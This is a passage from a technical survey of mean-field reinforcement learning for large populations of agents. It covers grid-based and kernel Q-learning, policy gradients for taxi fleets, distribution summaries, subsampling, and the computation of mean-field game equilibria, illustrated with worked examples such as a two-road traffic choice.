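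Under these assumptions, the weights cancel out of the average reward. If a(x) is the reward per unit share of agents in state x, the population's average reward from this source is

(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ W(i, j) a(xʲ) = (1/N) Σⱼ a(xʲ)

because each agent's total influence is 1. The right-hand side depends only on the ordinary histogram. Some agents have better neighbours than others, but the differences balance out across the population.

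Mondal and colleagues prove that the ordinary infinite model, which ignores the weights, then predicts any smooth policy's value with an error of order (√|X| + √|U|)/√N. The theorem requires the transitions to be Lipschitz in the weighted distributions and limits γ, as in their result on local policies.

However, these conditions on the transitions are too weak. Suppose a vehicle in zone 1 stays there with a probability equal to the share of vehicles it sees in zone 1, and a vehicle that leaves never returns. Suppose also that each vehicle puts all its weight on itself, which the theorem allows. Every vehicle in zone 1 then sees a share of 1 and stays. If half the fleet starts there, half remains there forever. The infinite model predicts that the share in zone 1 falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16 and so on, and the difference doesn't shrink as N grows.

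The cancellation is a sound reason to ignore the weights if the weights affect only the reward and agents' actions and movements don't depend on other agents. If actions or movements do depend on other agents, most agents' weighted distributions must also stay close to the population's. This is plausible when each agent reacts to many others and its position in the network is unrelated to its state.

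Mondal and colleagues also tested a network of firms that invest in the quality of their products. Each firm's chance of improving and its reward both depended on the average quality of five other firms. The gap between the infinite model's prediction and the simulated value shrank as the number of firms grew, even when the reward was slightly nonlinear. This suggests that the approximation can be useful outside the safe case, though the error may level off above zero.

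When location matters too much for this, a graphon model gives each position in the network its own distribution. The limit has infinitely many positions, so a program has to group them into finitely many cells. The planner then has a separate distribution for each cell, much as it would for each class in a population with many classes.

### A shared state or one powerful agent

The agents may also all depend on something outside the population, such as passenger demand or the weather. *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* represents this with a random global state g, which the population can influence. Every agent observes g, so a policy takes the form π(u|x, μ, g).

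The agents' full situations are no longer independent, because they all include the same global state g. But given g and everyone's actions, the agents' own states still change independently, so the error in their distribution after one step is of order 1/√N. If the probabilities of the next global state depend smoothly on the population, this small error rarely changes which global state comes next. The paper proves that the value error is still of order (√|X| + √|U|)/√N, regardless of the number of global states.

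Thresholds are also a problem here. If the city closes a bridge whenever more than half the fleet is in zone 1, the bridge can be open in the infinite model but closed for the real fleet, no matter how large the fleet is.

One powerful agent causes a similar problem. In a model with a major agent and many minor ones, such as a grid operator that sets prices for thousands of households, the major agent's influence doesn't shrink as N grows. The model has to record the major agent's actual state instead of a distribution. Treating it as a class of its own doesn't make it predictable, because a class with one member contributes 1/√1 = 1 to the error bound for reactions within classes.

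If the major agent follows a fixed rule, g can include its state, and the probabilities for the next global state can account for its rule. If the planner also controls the major agent, each decision in the mean-field MDP must include both the major agent's action and the shared rule for the minor agents. The major agent may also have to respond to the whole population, but it can base its decisions on a sample of minor agents rather than the full histogram.

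## Learning a policy whose input is a distribution

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities and rewards can't solve the mean-field MDP's Bellman equation directly, so it has to try decision rules and observe how the population responds. It usually does this in a simulator that takes a distribution and a decision rule and returns the next distribution and the population's average reward.

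Q-learning is a standard way to learn such a policy. It estimates Q(μ, h), the total discounted reward from using rule h at distribution μ and the best rules afterwards. Once the learner has good estimates, it picks the rule with the highest Q for the current μ.

For a single agent, Q depends on the agent's state x and action u. These inputs aren't enough for a population. The value of having zone 1's vehicles wait depends on what the vehicles in zones 2 and 3 do in the same step, because all the vehicles together determine the next distribution. Gu and colleagues therefore derive a Bellman equation for Q that uses the whole distribution and the whole rule.

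### Q-learning on a grid of distributions

A table can't list infinitely many distributions, so the simplest algorithm in Carmona and Laurière's monograph uses a finite grid. One natural grid contains every distribution whose shares are multiples of 1/M. An update then works as follows:

1. Start at a grid point μ and choose a rule h, usually the best one so far but sometimes a random one.
2. Observe the average reward R(μ, h) and the next distribution.
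3. Round the next distribution to the nearest grid point μ′.
4. Replace Q(μ, h) with (1 − η) Q(μ, h) + η ( R(μ, h) + γ max Q(μ′, h′) ), where the maximum is over all rules h′.

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far each observation moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best value at μ′ is 6 and γ is 0.9. The reward plus the discounted best value is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so with η = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 6.4, which gives 5.14.

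The grid points are exactly the possible histograms of M agents, so there are C(M + |X| − 1, |X| − 1) of them. The table also needs a column for each rule, and there are |U|^|X| rules if all agents in the same state take the same action.

| Model | States, actions | Grid points, M = 10 | Grid points, M = 30 | Rules | Table entries, M = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-zone fleet, wait or cruise in each zone | 3, 2 | 66 | 496 | 8 | 3,968 |
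| Cybersecurity | 4, 2 | 286 | 5,456 | 16 | 87,296 |
| Agents on a line of 11 positions | 11, 3 | 184,756 | about 8.5 × 10⁸ | 177,147 | about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |

Halving the spacing of a fine grid multiplies the number of points by about 2^(|X|−1), which is 8 for the cybersecurity model. Rules that randomize actions need a second grid for the action probabilities. If the planner can set each of the four probabilities in the cybersecurity model to a multiple of 0.1, there are 14,641 rules instead of 16, and the table has about 80 million entries.

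Rounding can also distort the dynamics. Suppose the vehicles in the three-zone fleet move only a tenth as often as before. The distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) then becomes (0.577, 0.309, 0.114) after one step. On a grid with M = 10, the nearest point is still (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the learner's rounded distribution never changes. Without rounding, the share of vehicles in zone 1 falls from 60% to about 24% in the long run. A finer grid lets the rounded distribution get closer to this limit, but it still stops changing once the steps are too small to reach a new grid point.

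Carmona and Laurière bound the error that the grid causes. Let δ be the largest distance from any distribution to its nearest grid point, and let L_R and L again limit how strongly the reward and the next distribution depend on μ. If γL is below 1, their bound for deterministic rules simplifies to

error in Q ≤ ε + L_R δ/((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

Here ε is the error that remains because training is finite. More training reduces ε, but only a finer grid reduces the second term. This term closely resembles the earlier bound on the value gap for N agents, with the rounding error in place of the random error.

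Carmona and Laurière use Euclidean distances, but the argument also works with the ℓ1 distance. Suppose the planner in the original three-zone example chooses whether zone 1's vehicles wait or cruise. Then L is 0.7, because waiting vehicles behave very differently from those in zone 3. With γ = 0.9 and individual rewards between −1 and 1, the second term is 3.6 for M = 10 and 1.2 for M = 30, compared with a maximum total reward of 10.

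### How many updates the table needs

The theorem also gives a number of updates that is enough to make ε small. It assumes that the learner visits every table entry at least once in any T consecutive updates, so T is at least the number of entries. Even with the best learning-rate schedule the theorem allows, the sufficient number of updates grows like T^4.3. The cybersecurity table has 87,296 entries, so this factor alone is at least about 10²¹.

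The bound is so large partly because it allows for common noise, which forces the learner to average over many visits to each entry. Without common noise, the same μ and h always lead to the same next distribution, so the learner can recover the whole rounded model by querying each entry once, then finish the calculation without further data. Gu and colleagues base their method on this.

Carmona and Laurière's own experiment needed nowhere near 10²¹ updates. They set M = 30 and let the planner choose one action for each of the four kinds of computer. A step lasts 0.2 time units, and the cost is 0.3 times the share of defended computers plus 0.5 times the share of infected ones. They compared three ways of training:

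- updating every entry in each round, using the exact expected value of the next state
- updating one rule per distribution in each round, using one sampled transition
- updating entries only along simulated paths of 50 steps

All three methods brought the population to the same steady state from four starting distributions. The paths differed slightly from a reference solution because of the grid. The methods also learned to stabilise the system when the intensity of attacks varied randomly. Carmona and Laurière didn't check whether the third method visits every entry often enough for their theorem to apply.

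The test is easy in one respect, because the planner gives little weight to future costs. The discount factor is 0.25 per step. A change of protection takes 1.25 time units on average after the planner requests it, and a cost that far in the future has a weight of only about 0.0002. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about problems in which early sacrifices bring benefits much later.

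Small errors in the table can also make the learner choose the wrong rule. If two rules differ in value by less than twice the error, the table may rank them in the wrong order. Carmona and Laurière guarantee that the learner finds the best rules only if these beat all others by a large enough margin, and this margin may shrink as the grid gets finer. However, a wrong choice between nearly equal rules reduces the value only slightly. A policy that always follows a table with error ε′ loses at most 2ε′/(1 − γ) in value.

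A policy stored in a table is constant within each grid cell and can jump at cell boundaries. The finite-population theorems that require a smooth policy therefore don't apply to it, even if the underlying model is smooth.

### Neural networks in place of the table

Carmona and Laurière also train neural networks on the exact distribution, using the deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) algorithm. One network, the actor, takes μ as input and outputs a rule. A second network, the critic, takes μ and a rule and estimates Q. The learner trains the critic to match the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next distribution, and adjusts the actor in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. It adds random noise to the actor's rules to explore alternatives.

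For the cybersecurity model, each network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and together the networks had fewer than 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 87,296 entries in the table. After 500 training episodes, the population followed the reference solution more closely with the networks than with the table. Carmona and Laurière credit this to the absence of a grid, but the networks also had the advantages of choosing any action probability between 0 and 1 and using time steps half as long.

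In a second example, agents on a line of 11 positions can move left, stay or move right, and the planner wants them to match a target distribution centred on the sixth position. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and the population also incurs a penalty of twice the Euclidean distance between its distribution and the target. Agents have no individual noise, so if they all start in one place and follow a deterministic rule, they stay together. The planner needs random rules to spread them out, which makes a table even less practical.

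Carmona and Laurière trained DDPG for 3,000 episodes of 50 steps. The final distribution was very close to the target, and slightly less close when a common shock shifted all agents one position left or right in 10% of steps. The convergence theorem for the tabular method doesn't extend to DDPG's neural networks.

### Averaging over nearby grid points

Gu and colleagues also use a grid, but they estimate the value of a distribution and rule as a weighted average of the values at nearby grid points instead of rounding to a single point. A function called a kernel sets the weights. Most of their kernels give more weight to closer points and none to points beyond a fixed distance.

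This helps with the slow fleet. The distribution (0.577, 0.309, 0.114) is a mixture of three grid points: 77% of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 9% of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and 14% of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the learner averages the values at these points with these weights, even a small movement changes the estimate, whereas rounding would erase the movement.

The algorithm first collects a reward and a next distribution near every grid point. It then repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to these data, and each round reduces the remaining error by a factor of γ. If the simulator can start exactly at the grid points, and every pair of a distribution and a rule is within δ of one of them, the final error in Q is at most

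2L_r δ/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(2L_P + 1)))

where L_r limits how strongly the average reward depends on the distribution and the rule. As in Gu and colleagues' theorem for N agents, the condition γ(2L_P + 1) < 1 allows only weak interactions unless γ is small.

Their published bound has another term, for samples that are near the grid points but not exactly on them. This term is proportional to δ times the steepness of the kernel. A kernel that reaches only a distance δ has to rise and fall within that distance, so its steepness grows like 1/δ and the term doesn't shrink as the grid gets finer. The term disappears if the learner queries the simulator exactly at the grid points, as Gu and colleagues do in their experiments.

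A learner that can't choose where to start has to steer the population towards each grid point. Let G be the number of rules on the grid, E the number of grid points (pairs of a distribution and a rule), and ρ the probability of exploring at random. If some sequence of at most j rules brings the population close to any desired distribution, the expected time to cover the grid is at most

(j + 1)(G/ρ)^(j+1) ln E

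N doesn't appear in this formula, whereas the corresponding bound for learning with joint states grows exponentially with N. But the formula grows very quickly with the numbers of states and actions. With the 14,641 random rules of the cybersecurity model and j = 3, G^(j+1) is about 5 × 10¹⁶. Hackers also keep infecting computers in that model, so no sequence of rules can bring the population arbitrarily close to having no infections. The theorem doesn't apply in such cases, and the learner needs a simulator that can start anywhere.

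Gu and colleagues tested the method on senders that share a communication link with a capacity of 0.4 packets per sender in each round. Some packets are lost when the senders exceed this capacity. The reward rises with the amount of data sent and falls with delays and losses. They trained the policy on the infinite-population model with a grid spacing of 0.1, then ran it with 5 to 100 senders.

With 65 or more senders, the best kernel earned an average reward of 1.4, compared with 1.07 for rounding to the nearest grid point and 1.2 for averaging the three nearest points. With ten or fewer senders, the methods performed about equally well. A grid with spacing 0.1 contains all the histograms of ten agents, so rounding has little effect in that case.

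Deep PPQ, an existing method for this kind of problem, did best with fewer than 35 senders but got worse as the number grew. The kernel method did better than Deep PPQ with more than 40. The discount factor was only 0.5, so this problem also had a short horizon.

### Policy gradients and sample complexity

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the parameters θ of a policy to increase the policy's estimated value. The *natural* policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities rather than θ, because changes of the same size to different parameters can have very different effects on the policy.

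*Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses this method for populations that share a global state. It shows that about ε⁻³ samples are enough to find a policy whose value for N agents is within a constant multiple of

max{ ε, (√|X| + √|U|)/√N }

of the optimum. Making ε ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many samples, whatever the number of states. For comparison, a grid of distributions and random rules for the cybersecurity model gets about 10⁷ times as many points when its spacing is ten times smaller.

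For a fixed ε, the sample count doesn't depend on N. But ε should match the error of the mean-field approximation, since reducing ε much below that error doesn't improve the guarantee. The error is proportional to 1/√N, so the useful number of samples grows like N^1.5. For a fleet a hundred times larger, it is worth training on a thousand times as many samples.

The rate ε⁻³ leaves out constants that can be large. A policy-gradient method is also limited to policies that its parameters can express. If a network is too simple to represent a good response to congestion, more samples won't fix this.

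### Learning from sampled counts

The methods so far train on the infinite population or treat it as the target. *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation For Collective Multiagent Planning* instead trains on sampled counts for the actual N agents, so the training data include the random fluctuations of a finite fleet. The simulator draws whole tables of counts from the distribution produced by the multinomial updates.

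The policy is a neural network π(u|x, o), where o is what an agent in state x observes about the histogram. To improve it, the learner needs the gradient of the expected total reward. The probability of everyone's actions in one step is a product over agents, so its logarithm is a sum. Agents in the same state that take the same action contribute equal terms, and the learner can group them:

∇V = E[ Σ_t Σₓ,ᵤ n_t(x, u) ∇log π(u|x, o) f(x, u, o) ]

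Moving the policy parameters in the direction ∇log π makes action u more likely in state x. The function f is the critic's estimate of how much one agent contributes to the future total reward by taking that action. The formula therefore makes valuable actions more likely, and gives more weight to those that many agents take. It can be computed from the counts n_t(x, u) without tracking individual agents' paths.

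This form relies on a critic that is a sum over state-action pairs. The estimated value of everyone's actions is

Q ≈ Σₓ,ᵤ n_t(x, u) f(x, u, o)

A standard policy gradient would multiply each agent's ∇log π by this whole sum. With 8,000 taxis, that produces 64 million products, one for each pair of taxis. Given the current histogram, the taxis choose their actions independently, so the products that pair two different taxis average to zero and add only noise. Nguyen and colleagues drop these products and keep the 8,000 that pair a taxi's action with its own estimated contribution.

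The critic's training uses the same split. One option is to compare its total estimate with the fleet's total future reward, but errors can then cancel. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of waiting by 2 for each of five vehicles, and underestimates the value of cruising by 2 for each of five others. The total is exactly right, so the critic has nothing to correct. Nguyen and colleagues instead use the count tables to compute V(x, u), the expected future reward of one agent that takes action u in state x, and minimise

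Σ n_t(x, u) ( f(x, u, o) − V(x, u) )²

In the example, this sum is 5 × 4 + 5 × 4 = 40, so the critic receives a clear signal. The squared error of the total is at most N times this sum, so reducing the sum also keeps the total accurate.

### The taxi experiment

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on their 81-zone taxi model, which represents a day in a large Asian city as 48 half-hour steps. They took passenger demand from a year of GPS records, and the goal was to maximise the fleet's daily profit. They ran the experiment with 4,000 and 8,000 taxis and compared three policies:

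| Policy | What a driver sees | Profit relative to the first policy, 8,000 taxis |
|---|---|---|
| No counts | Own zone | 100% |
| Local count | Own zone and the number of taxis there | about 137% |
| Neighbourhood | Taxi counts and demand in the zone and its roughly eight neighbours | 164% |

The neighbourhood policy earned 20% more than the local-count policy. Part of this gain may come from the demand data for neighbouring zones rather than from the additional taxi counts.

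An older method used a table with at least two ranges for each of the nine observations, or at least 2⁹ = 512 combinations per step. It hadn't converged after 30,000 iterations, and its result was worse than when drivers saw only one count. The neural network could handle the additional inputs. Splitting the critic's training was just as important. The two versions that trained the critic on the fleet's total reward didn't converge, even though their networks had the same parameters.

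The experiment showed that a learner could train one policy for thousands of agents on realistic data, although it measured profits only in a simulator. SALT, a more recent fleet method, gives each vehicle its own target, so its policy doesn't need counts.

### When the histogram itself is too large

The neighbourhood policy uses only nine of the 81 taxi counts. Reducing the input like this becomes essential when agents have many possible states. If each taxi also has one of ten battery levels, there are 810 states, and even a neural network needs a lot of data to learn how the share of taxis in each one matters.

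Many ways of compressing a distribution have the same form. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, write it as

m = Σₓ,ᵤ ν(x, u) f(x, u)

where ν(x, u) is the share of agents that are in state x and take action u. The features f(x, u) are now a list of d numbers that describe one agent, and m is their average over the population. The histogram itself is a special case with one feature for each state. Other choices of f give shorter summaries. The table compares three of them for drones whose states consist of a position and a velocity, which together have six coordinates.

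| Summary | Features of one agent | Length of the summary | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | 1 for the agent's bin, 0 for all others | 1,000,000 with ten intervals per coordinate | Differences within a bin |
| Means and second moments | The coordinates and their pairwise products | 27 | Other aspects of the shape, such as separate clusters |
| Kernel features | Closeness to each of d reference points | d | Fine detail, and regions far from every reference point |

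Bins can represent a distribution of any shape if they are small enough, but their number grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. They also create artificial jumps. If agents' positions range from 0 to 1 and two bins meet at 0.5, a group that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 shifts all its weight from one bin to the other. With kernel features centred on 0.25 and 0.75, its weights might change only from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52). Gu and colleagues suggest this kind of kernel representation, called a mean embedding, for agents with continuous states.

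Means and other moments are much shorter summaries than a histogram, and sometimes they keep everything the optimal policy needs. In the linear-quadratic model that Carmona and Laurière study, an agent's cost depends on the population only through the average state and the average action. The optimal policy uses only two matrices, one for the agent's deviation from the average state and one for the average state itself. Carmona and Laurière prove that policy-gradient methods can find these matrices, and that a simulator with finitely many agents is enough to get close to the optimum.

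Outside such models, moments can miss important differences between distributions. Drones split evenly between positions 0 and 1 have the same mean position as drones all at 0.5, but a very different risk of collision. The second moment distinguishes these two cases, but other pairs of distributions have the same mean and second moment.

A summary that determines today's reward may still omit information needed for planning. Suppose the three-zone fleet's reward depends only on zone 1's share. This share is 0.6 in both (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), but one step later it is 0.37 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, so the same summary can lead to different future rewards. To serve as the state of an MDP, a summary must also determine its own next value, given the rule and any common shock. Similarly, Makkar and colleagues prove that even when rewards and transitions depend only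 on m, today's m may not determine the value of an action, because two policies can produce the same m today and different ones later. Their algorithm therefore evaluates actions along the whole future path of m.

### Looking at only k agents

A planner can also save effort by observing a random sample of the population. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) study one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and N local agents. At each step, the global agent sees its own state and the states of only k local agents. Each local agent sees its own state and the global agent's.

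A small sample has far fewer possible histograms than the full population, but it introduces sampling error. If 30% of a large population is in some state, the share in a random sample of k agents has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points for k = 10 and 4.6 for k = 100.

Anand and Karmarkar's method alternates between two learning problems. First, it fixes the local agents' shared policy and trains the global agent with Q-learning on a small system of k local agents. Then it fixes the global agent's policy and trains the shared local policy. In the second problem, the global agent's actions depend on a sample of other agents that the local agent can't observe, so the method restructures the problem into episodes that a standard single-agent algorithm can handle.

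This process provably reaches, with high probability, an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of agents sampled. This rate doesn't depend on the population size N, so a sample of 100 agents gives a similar guarantee for a population of a thousand as for a million. If k grows in proportion to log N, the number of training samples grows only like a power of log N, but the error falls very slowly. Going from a thousand agents to a million doubles log N and reduces the error by only about 30%.

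An equilibrium can also earn less than the best joint policy, even though all the agents here share one reward. Suppose a dispatcher and a fleet earn 2 if both use depot A, 1 if both use depot B, and nothing if they choose differently. If both currently use B, neither gains by switching alone, so the alternating method may stop there.

The model also assumes that each local agent's reward and next state depend only on its own state and action and on the global agent's state. Local agents can't slow each other down on a crowded road, for example, so the theorem doesn't cover the congestion in the taxi and robot experiments.

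### Learning the summary from data

Bins, moments and reference points require a designer to choose the features f in advance. Makkar and colleagues learn f from recorded data, together with models of the rewards and transitions. Each record contains the path of one representative agent and a sample of K other agents at every step. The records don't contain the exact distribution m, so the error bound includes a term for estimating it from these samples.

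The test is a routing game on a network with five origins, five destinations, and two layers of four nodes in between. An agent's state is its origin-destination pair, which gives 25 states. Its action is a choice of one node in each middle layer, which gives 16 actions. The full distribution over states and actions therefore has 25 × 16 = 400 entries.

An agent's travel time, however, depends only on how crowded the roads on its route are. The network has 56 roads: 20 from the origins to the first layer, 16 between the two layers and 20 to the destinations. If f records which of these roads a route uses, the 56 entries of m are the traffic on each road, and they determine every agent's reward. The learner isn't given information about which routes share a road, so it has to learn a useful summary from the observed rewards.

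Makkar and colleagues compared models with the same number of neural-network parameters and amount of training. Models that learned a short summary predicted rewards better than methods that didn't fully use this structure, and produced policies closer to equilibrium. With enough data, their performance approached that of a model given the true mean field.

The game lasts only one step, so the experiment doesn't test whether a learned summary remains adequate as the population moves. The theory applies to several steps, but assumes that the true features are among the candidates and that the records cover the relevant behaviour well enough. A summary learned from uncrowded roads, for instance, may leave out a bottleneck that appears only when a new policy sends everyone the same way. Makkar and colleagues study agents with their own rewards, but note that a similar approach could work for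 a cooperative population.

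## Agents with their own rewards or their own learning

In a mean-field game, each agent maximises its own reward and takes the population's distribution as given. Makkar and colleagues write J(π; η) for the expected reward of an agent that follows policy π while everyone else follows η. An equilibrium is a fixed point, a policy η for which π = η maximises J(π; η). A planner for a cooperative population instead maximises J(η; η), so a change of policy also changes the distribution.

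The oblivious equilibrium of Gabriel Weintraub, Lanier Benkard and Benjamin Van Roy is a concept in economics similar to the mean-field games of Huang, Malhamé and Caines and of Lasry and Lions. In this equilibrium, each firm in a large industry bases its decisions on its own state and the industry's long-run average state, and ignores its rivals' current states.

Yardim and colleagues define two kinds of mean-field equilibrium. A stationary equilibrium is a distribution μ* and a policy π* such that

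μ* = Φ(μ*, π*) and V(μ*, π*) = max over π of V(μ*, π)

Here V(μ, π) is the discounted reward of an agent that starts in a state drawn from μ and follows π while the population stays at μ. The first condition keeps the distribution stable, and the second makes the policy a best response to it. This stationary equilibrium suits traffic that has settled into a routine. In a finite-horizon equilibrium, which suits a single rush hour, the population starts from a known distribution and plays for H steps. The policy has a separate rule for each step, the distribution can change over time, and the policy must be a best response to the whole sequence of distributions it generates.

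Makkar and colleagues prove that a finite-horizon equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards and transitions are continuous in the distribution. There may be several equilibria, and some can be much worse than others for every agent.

### A choice of two roads

Suppose many drivers can cross a city by a ring road, which always takes 30 minutes, or by a bridge, which takes 10 + 25m minutes when a share m of the drivers use it. In equilibrium, both routes take equally long, so m = 0.8 and every trip takes 30 minutes, just as it would without the bridge.

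A planner would minimise the average time, m(10 + 25m) + (1 − m)30, by sending 40% of the drivers over the bridge. The average falls to 26 minutes, but the bridge takes only 20. A driver who always took it would save 6 minutes on average, so the exploitability of the planner's policy is 6. Each additional driver on the bridge delays all the others on it, but a self-interested driver ignores this delay. A toll that drivers dislike as much as a 10-minute delay would bring the equilibrium share down to 40%.

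Some populations fall between full cooperation and full competition. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (Shao, Shen and Laurière, 2025) studies a few large coalitions whose members cooperate with each other but compete with other coalitions. In the two-road example, the coalitions could be delivery companies of equal size, each minimising its own drivers' average time.

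| Who decides | Share on the bridge | Average trip, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One planner | 40% | 26.0 |
| Two companies | 53% | 26.4 |
| Ten companies | 73% | 28.7 |
| Each driver | 80% | 30.0 |

A company with half the drivers bears much of the delay it causes, so it uses the bridge sparingly. Unlike a single driver, it can't treat the distribution as given. Each coalition therefore solves its own mean-field MDP, in which the state includes every coalition's distribution. Shao and colleagues prove that if finite coalitions use the infinite model's equilibrium policies, none can gain more than order 1/√N by changing its policy, where N is the size of the smallest coalition. As in the cooperative theorems, the proof requires smooth policies and a small enough discount factor.

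### Using the limit equilibrium with N agents

The infinite model's equilibrium, in which each driver chooses the bridge with probability 0.8, is slightly wrong for N drivers. A driver who takes the bridge adds to its traffic, so their expected trip takes 30 + 5/N minutes. A driver who always took the ring road instead would save 4/N minutes on average, which is 24 seconds with ten drivers and about a quarter of a second with a thousand.

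This error is of order 1/N because the travel time is linear in m and there are no dynamics. For general finite-horizon games with Lipschitz rewards and transitions, Yardim and colleagues prove that the exploitability in the N-agent game is at most of order

H²(1 − Lᴴ)/((1 − L)√N), or H³/√N if L = 1

The proof compares the N-agent game with the infinite one twice, first for an agent that follows the equilibrium policy and then for an agent that deviates. An agent can't gain by deviating in the infinite game, so any gain in the finite game comes from the approximation errors in these two cases. The deviating agent changes the distribution only by order 1/N, so the main source of error is the randomness of the population.

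The bound depends heavily on the horizon. Keeping it the same when a long horizon doubles requires about 16 times as many agents if L is below 1, and 64 times as many if L is 1. If L is 1.5, going from 10 to 20 steps requires about 55,000 times as many. The lower bounds from the left-right game show that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable.

For stationary equilibria, Yardim and colleagues prove a bound of order (1 − γ)⁻³/√N if the population operator is non-expansive for every policy. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this bound a thousand times larger, and offsetting that increase takes a million times as many agents.

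### Why equilibria can be hard to compute

Taking N to infinity removes the number of agents from the problem, but an equilibrium may still be hard to find. Yardim and colleagues prove that several versions of the equilibrium problem are PPAD-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is also PPAD-complete. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems and conjecture that none exists.

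For stationary games, even finding an approximately stable distribution for a fixed policy is PPAD-complete. The proof encodes a circuit as a population, where the share of agents in each state represents a number in the circuit and the transition probabilities implement additions and comparisons. A stable distribution then gives numbers that satisfy every part of the circuit. Running the population forward from a known distribution is easy, but its distribution may never stabilize.

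A finite-horizon game avoids this difficulty because its starting distribution is known. But finding an equilibrium is still PPAD-complete, even with only two steps and transitions that don't depend on the population. It remains PPAD-complete when rewards are linear in μ, but that proof requires the desired accuracy to be part of the input, so an algorithm that is fast for moderate accuracy may still exist.

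To prove the linear case, Yardim and colleagues build a population game out of an arbitrary two-player game. Half the agents play as the first player and half as the second. Each agent picks a strategy in the first step and, in the second, receives its expected payoff against the other half's mix of strategies. At an equilibrium of the population game, the two halves' mixes therefore form an equilibrium of the two-player game.

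These results describe how computing time grows as games get larger, for example when they have more states. A game with few states, such as a choice between two roads, can still be easy to solve.

### What makes them computable

The two-road game also shows why the simplest algorithm, repeated best response, can fail. If everyone starts on the bridge, it takes 35 minutes, so they all switch to the ring road. The bridge then takes 10 minutes, so they all switch back. This cycle continues without ever reaching the equilibrium share of 80%.

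Regularisation makes the response gradual. Suppose each driver takes the bridge with probability 1/(1 + e^(d/τ)), where d is how many minutes longer the bridge took in the previous round. With τ = 10, each round shrinks the distance from the resting point by at least 37%. This shrinking makes the map a contraction, so the process converges. But at the resting point, 61% of drivers take the bridge instead of the equilibrium 80%, and a driver could save 1.8 minutes on average by always taking it. With τ = 1, the resting point is 75.5%, closer to the equilibrium, but the responses overshoot the resting point and never settle.

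Many convergence theorems for stationary games rely on both regularisation and the population operator being a contraction under every policy. Each policy then has exactly one stable distribution, which the population approaches from any starting point.

Monotone rewards offer a way to avoid the bias. Roughly, this condition means that a state becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded:

Σₓ (μ(x) − μ′(x)) (r(x, μ) − r(x, μ′)) ≤ 0 for any two distributions μ and μ′

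The bridge satisfies it because each additional driver makes the trip longer. If the transitions also don't depend on the population, two standard algorithms converge to an equilibrium, at least in their continuous-time versions.

The first, fictitious play, computes a best response to the average of all past distributions. In the two-road game, the first five responses are bridge, ring road, bridge, bridge, bridge. The average share on the bridge is then exactly 80%, and it rises and falls by less and less in later rounds.

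The second, online mirror descent, adds up each action's estimated values over all rounds and makes actions with higher totals more likely. The difference between the two roads' totals stops changing only when both roads take equally long. The smoothing parameter therefore affects how fast the algorithm learns but not the point it converges to, which regularisation does change.

### Policies that respond to the current distribution

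Agents can't compute the path of μ in advance if the starting distribution is unknown or common noise changes it along the way. A master policy therefore takes μ as an input and is an equilibrium policy from every starting distribution.

*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (Wu, Lauriere and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to approximate such a policy. Its inputs are the agent's state, the time step, the histogram and, if there is common noise, all the shocks so far. Mirror descent needs the sum of all past value functions, which would mean storing and running every earlier network. Wu and colleagues avoid this by adding τ log π to the new values, where π is the previous policy. That policy's log-probabilities contain the earlier sum, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice of action.

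The table shows exploitability after 200 training iterations in tests with various starting distributions. In the exploration tasks, agents are rewarded for spreading out over a grid. In the beach task, they are rewarded for being near a bar but away from crowds. In the linear-quadratic task, they are rewarded for staying close to the population's average position.

| Task | Mirror descent without μ | Mirror descent with μ | Fictitious play with μ |
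|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration 1 | 163.4 | 78.2 | 84.8 |
| Exploration 2 | 159.7 | 60.0 | 72.7 |
| Beach bar | 61.7 | 22.1 | 40.1 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0 | 8.2 | 22.8 |

The first two columns use the same algorithm, so the difference between them comes from the additional input, which reduces exploitability by more than half in three tasks. In the fourth, the equilibrium policy hardly depends on μ, and the additional input only makes learning harder. Even the best policies in the first three tasks are some way from equilibrium. Wu and colleagues leave a convergence proof for future work.

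A self-interested agent may be unable to observe the whole distribution. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2026) lets agents estimate it from local counts. Each agent counts the others in the states it can see, exchanges counts with its neighbours, and assumes the remaining agents are spread evenly over the unreported states.

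For example, suppose the three-zone fleet has the histogram (6, 3, 1), and a vehicle in zone 1 can see only its own zone. It knows the other four vehicles are in zones 2 and 3, so it splits them evenly and estimates (6, 2, 2). If a vehicle in zone 2 reports a count of three, only one vehicle is left for zone 3 and the estimate becomes exact. In Benjamin and Abate's experiments, agents with one round of communication did about as well as agents that knew the true distribution. They did slightly worse in one task when the communication range was short.

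### When agents learn separately

In the equilibria so far, the agents share a policy even though their interests conflict. If each agent learns from its own experience, the agents' policies differ, and the histogram of physical states no longer determines what happens next.

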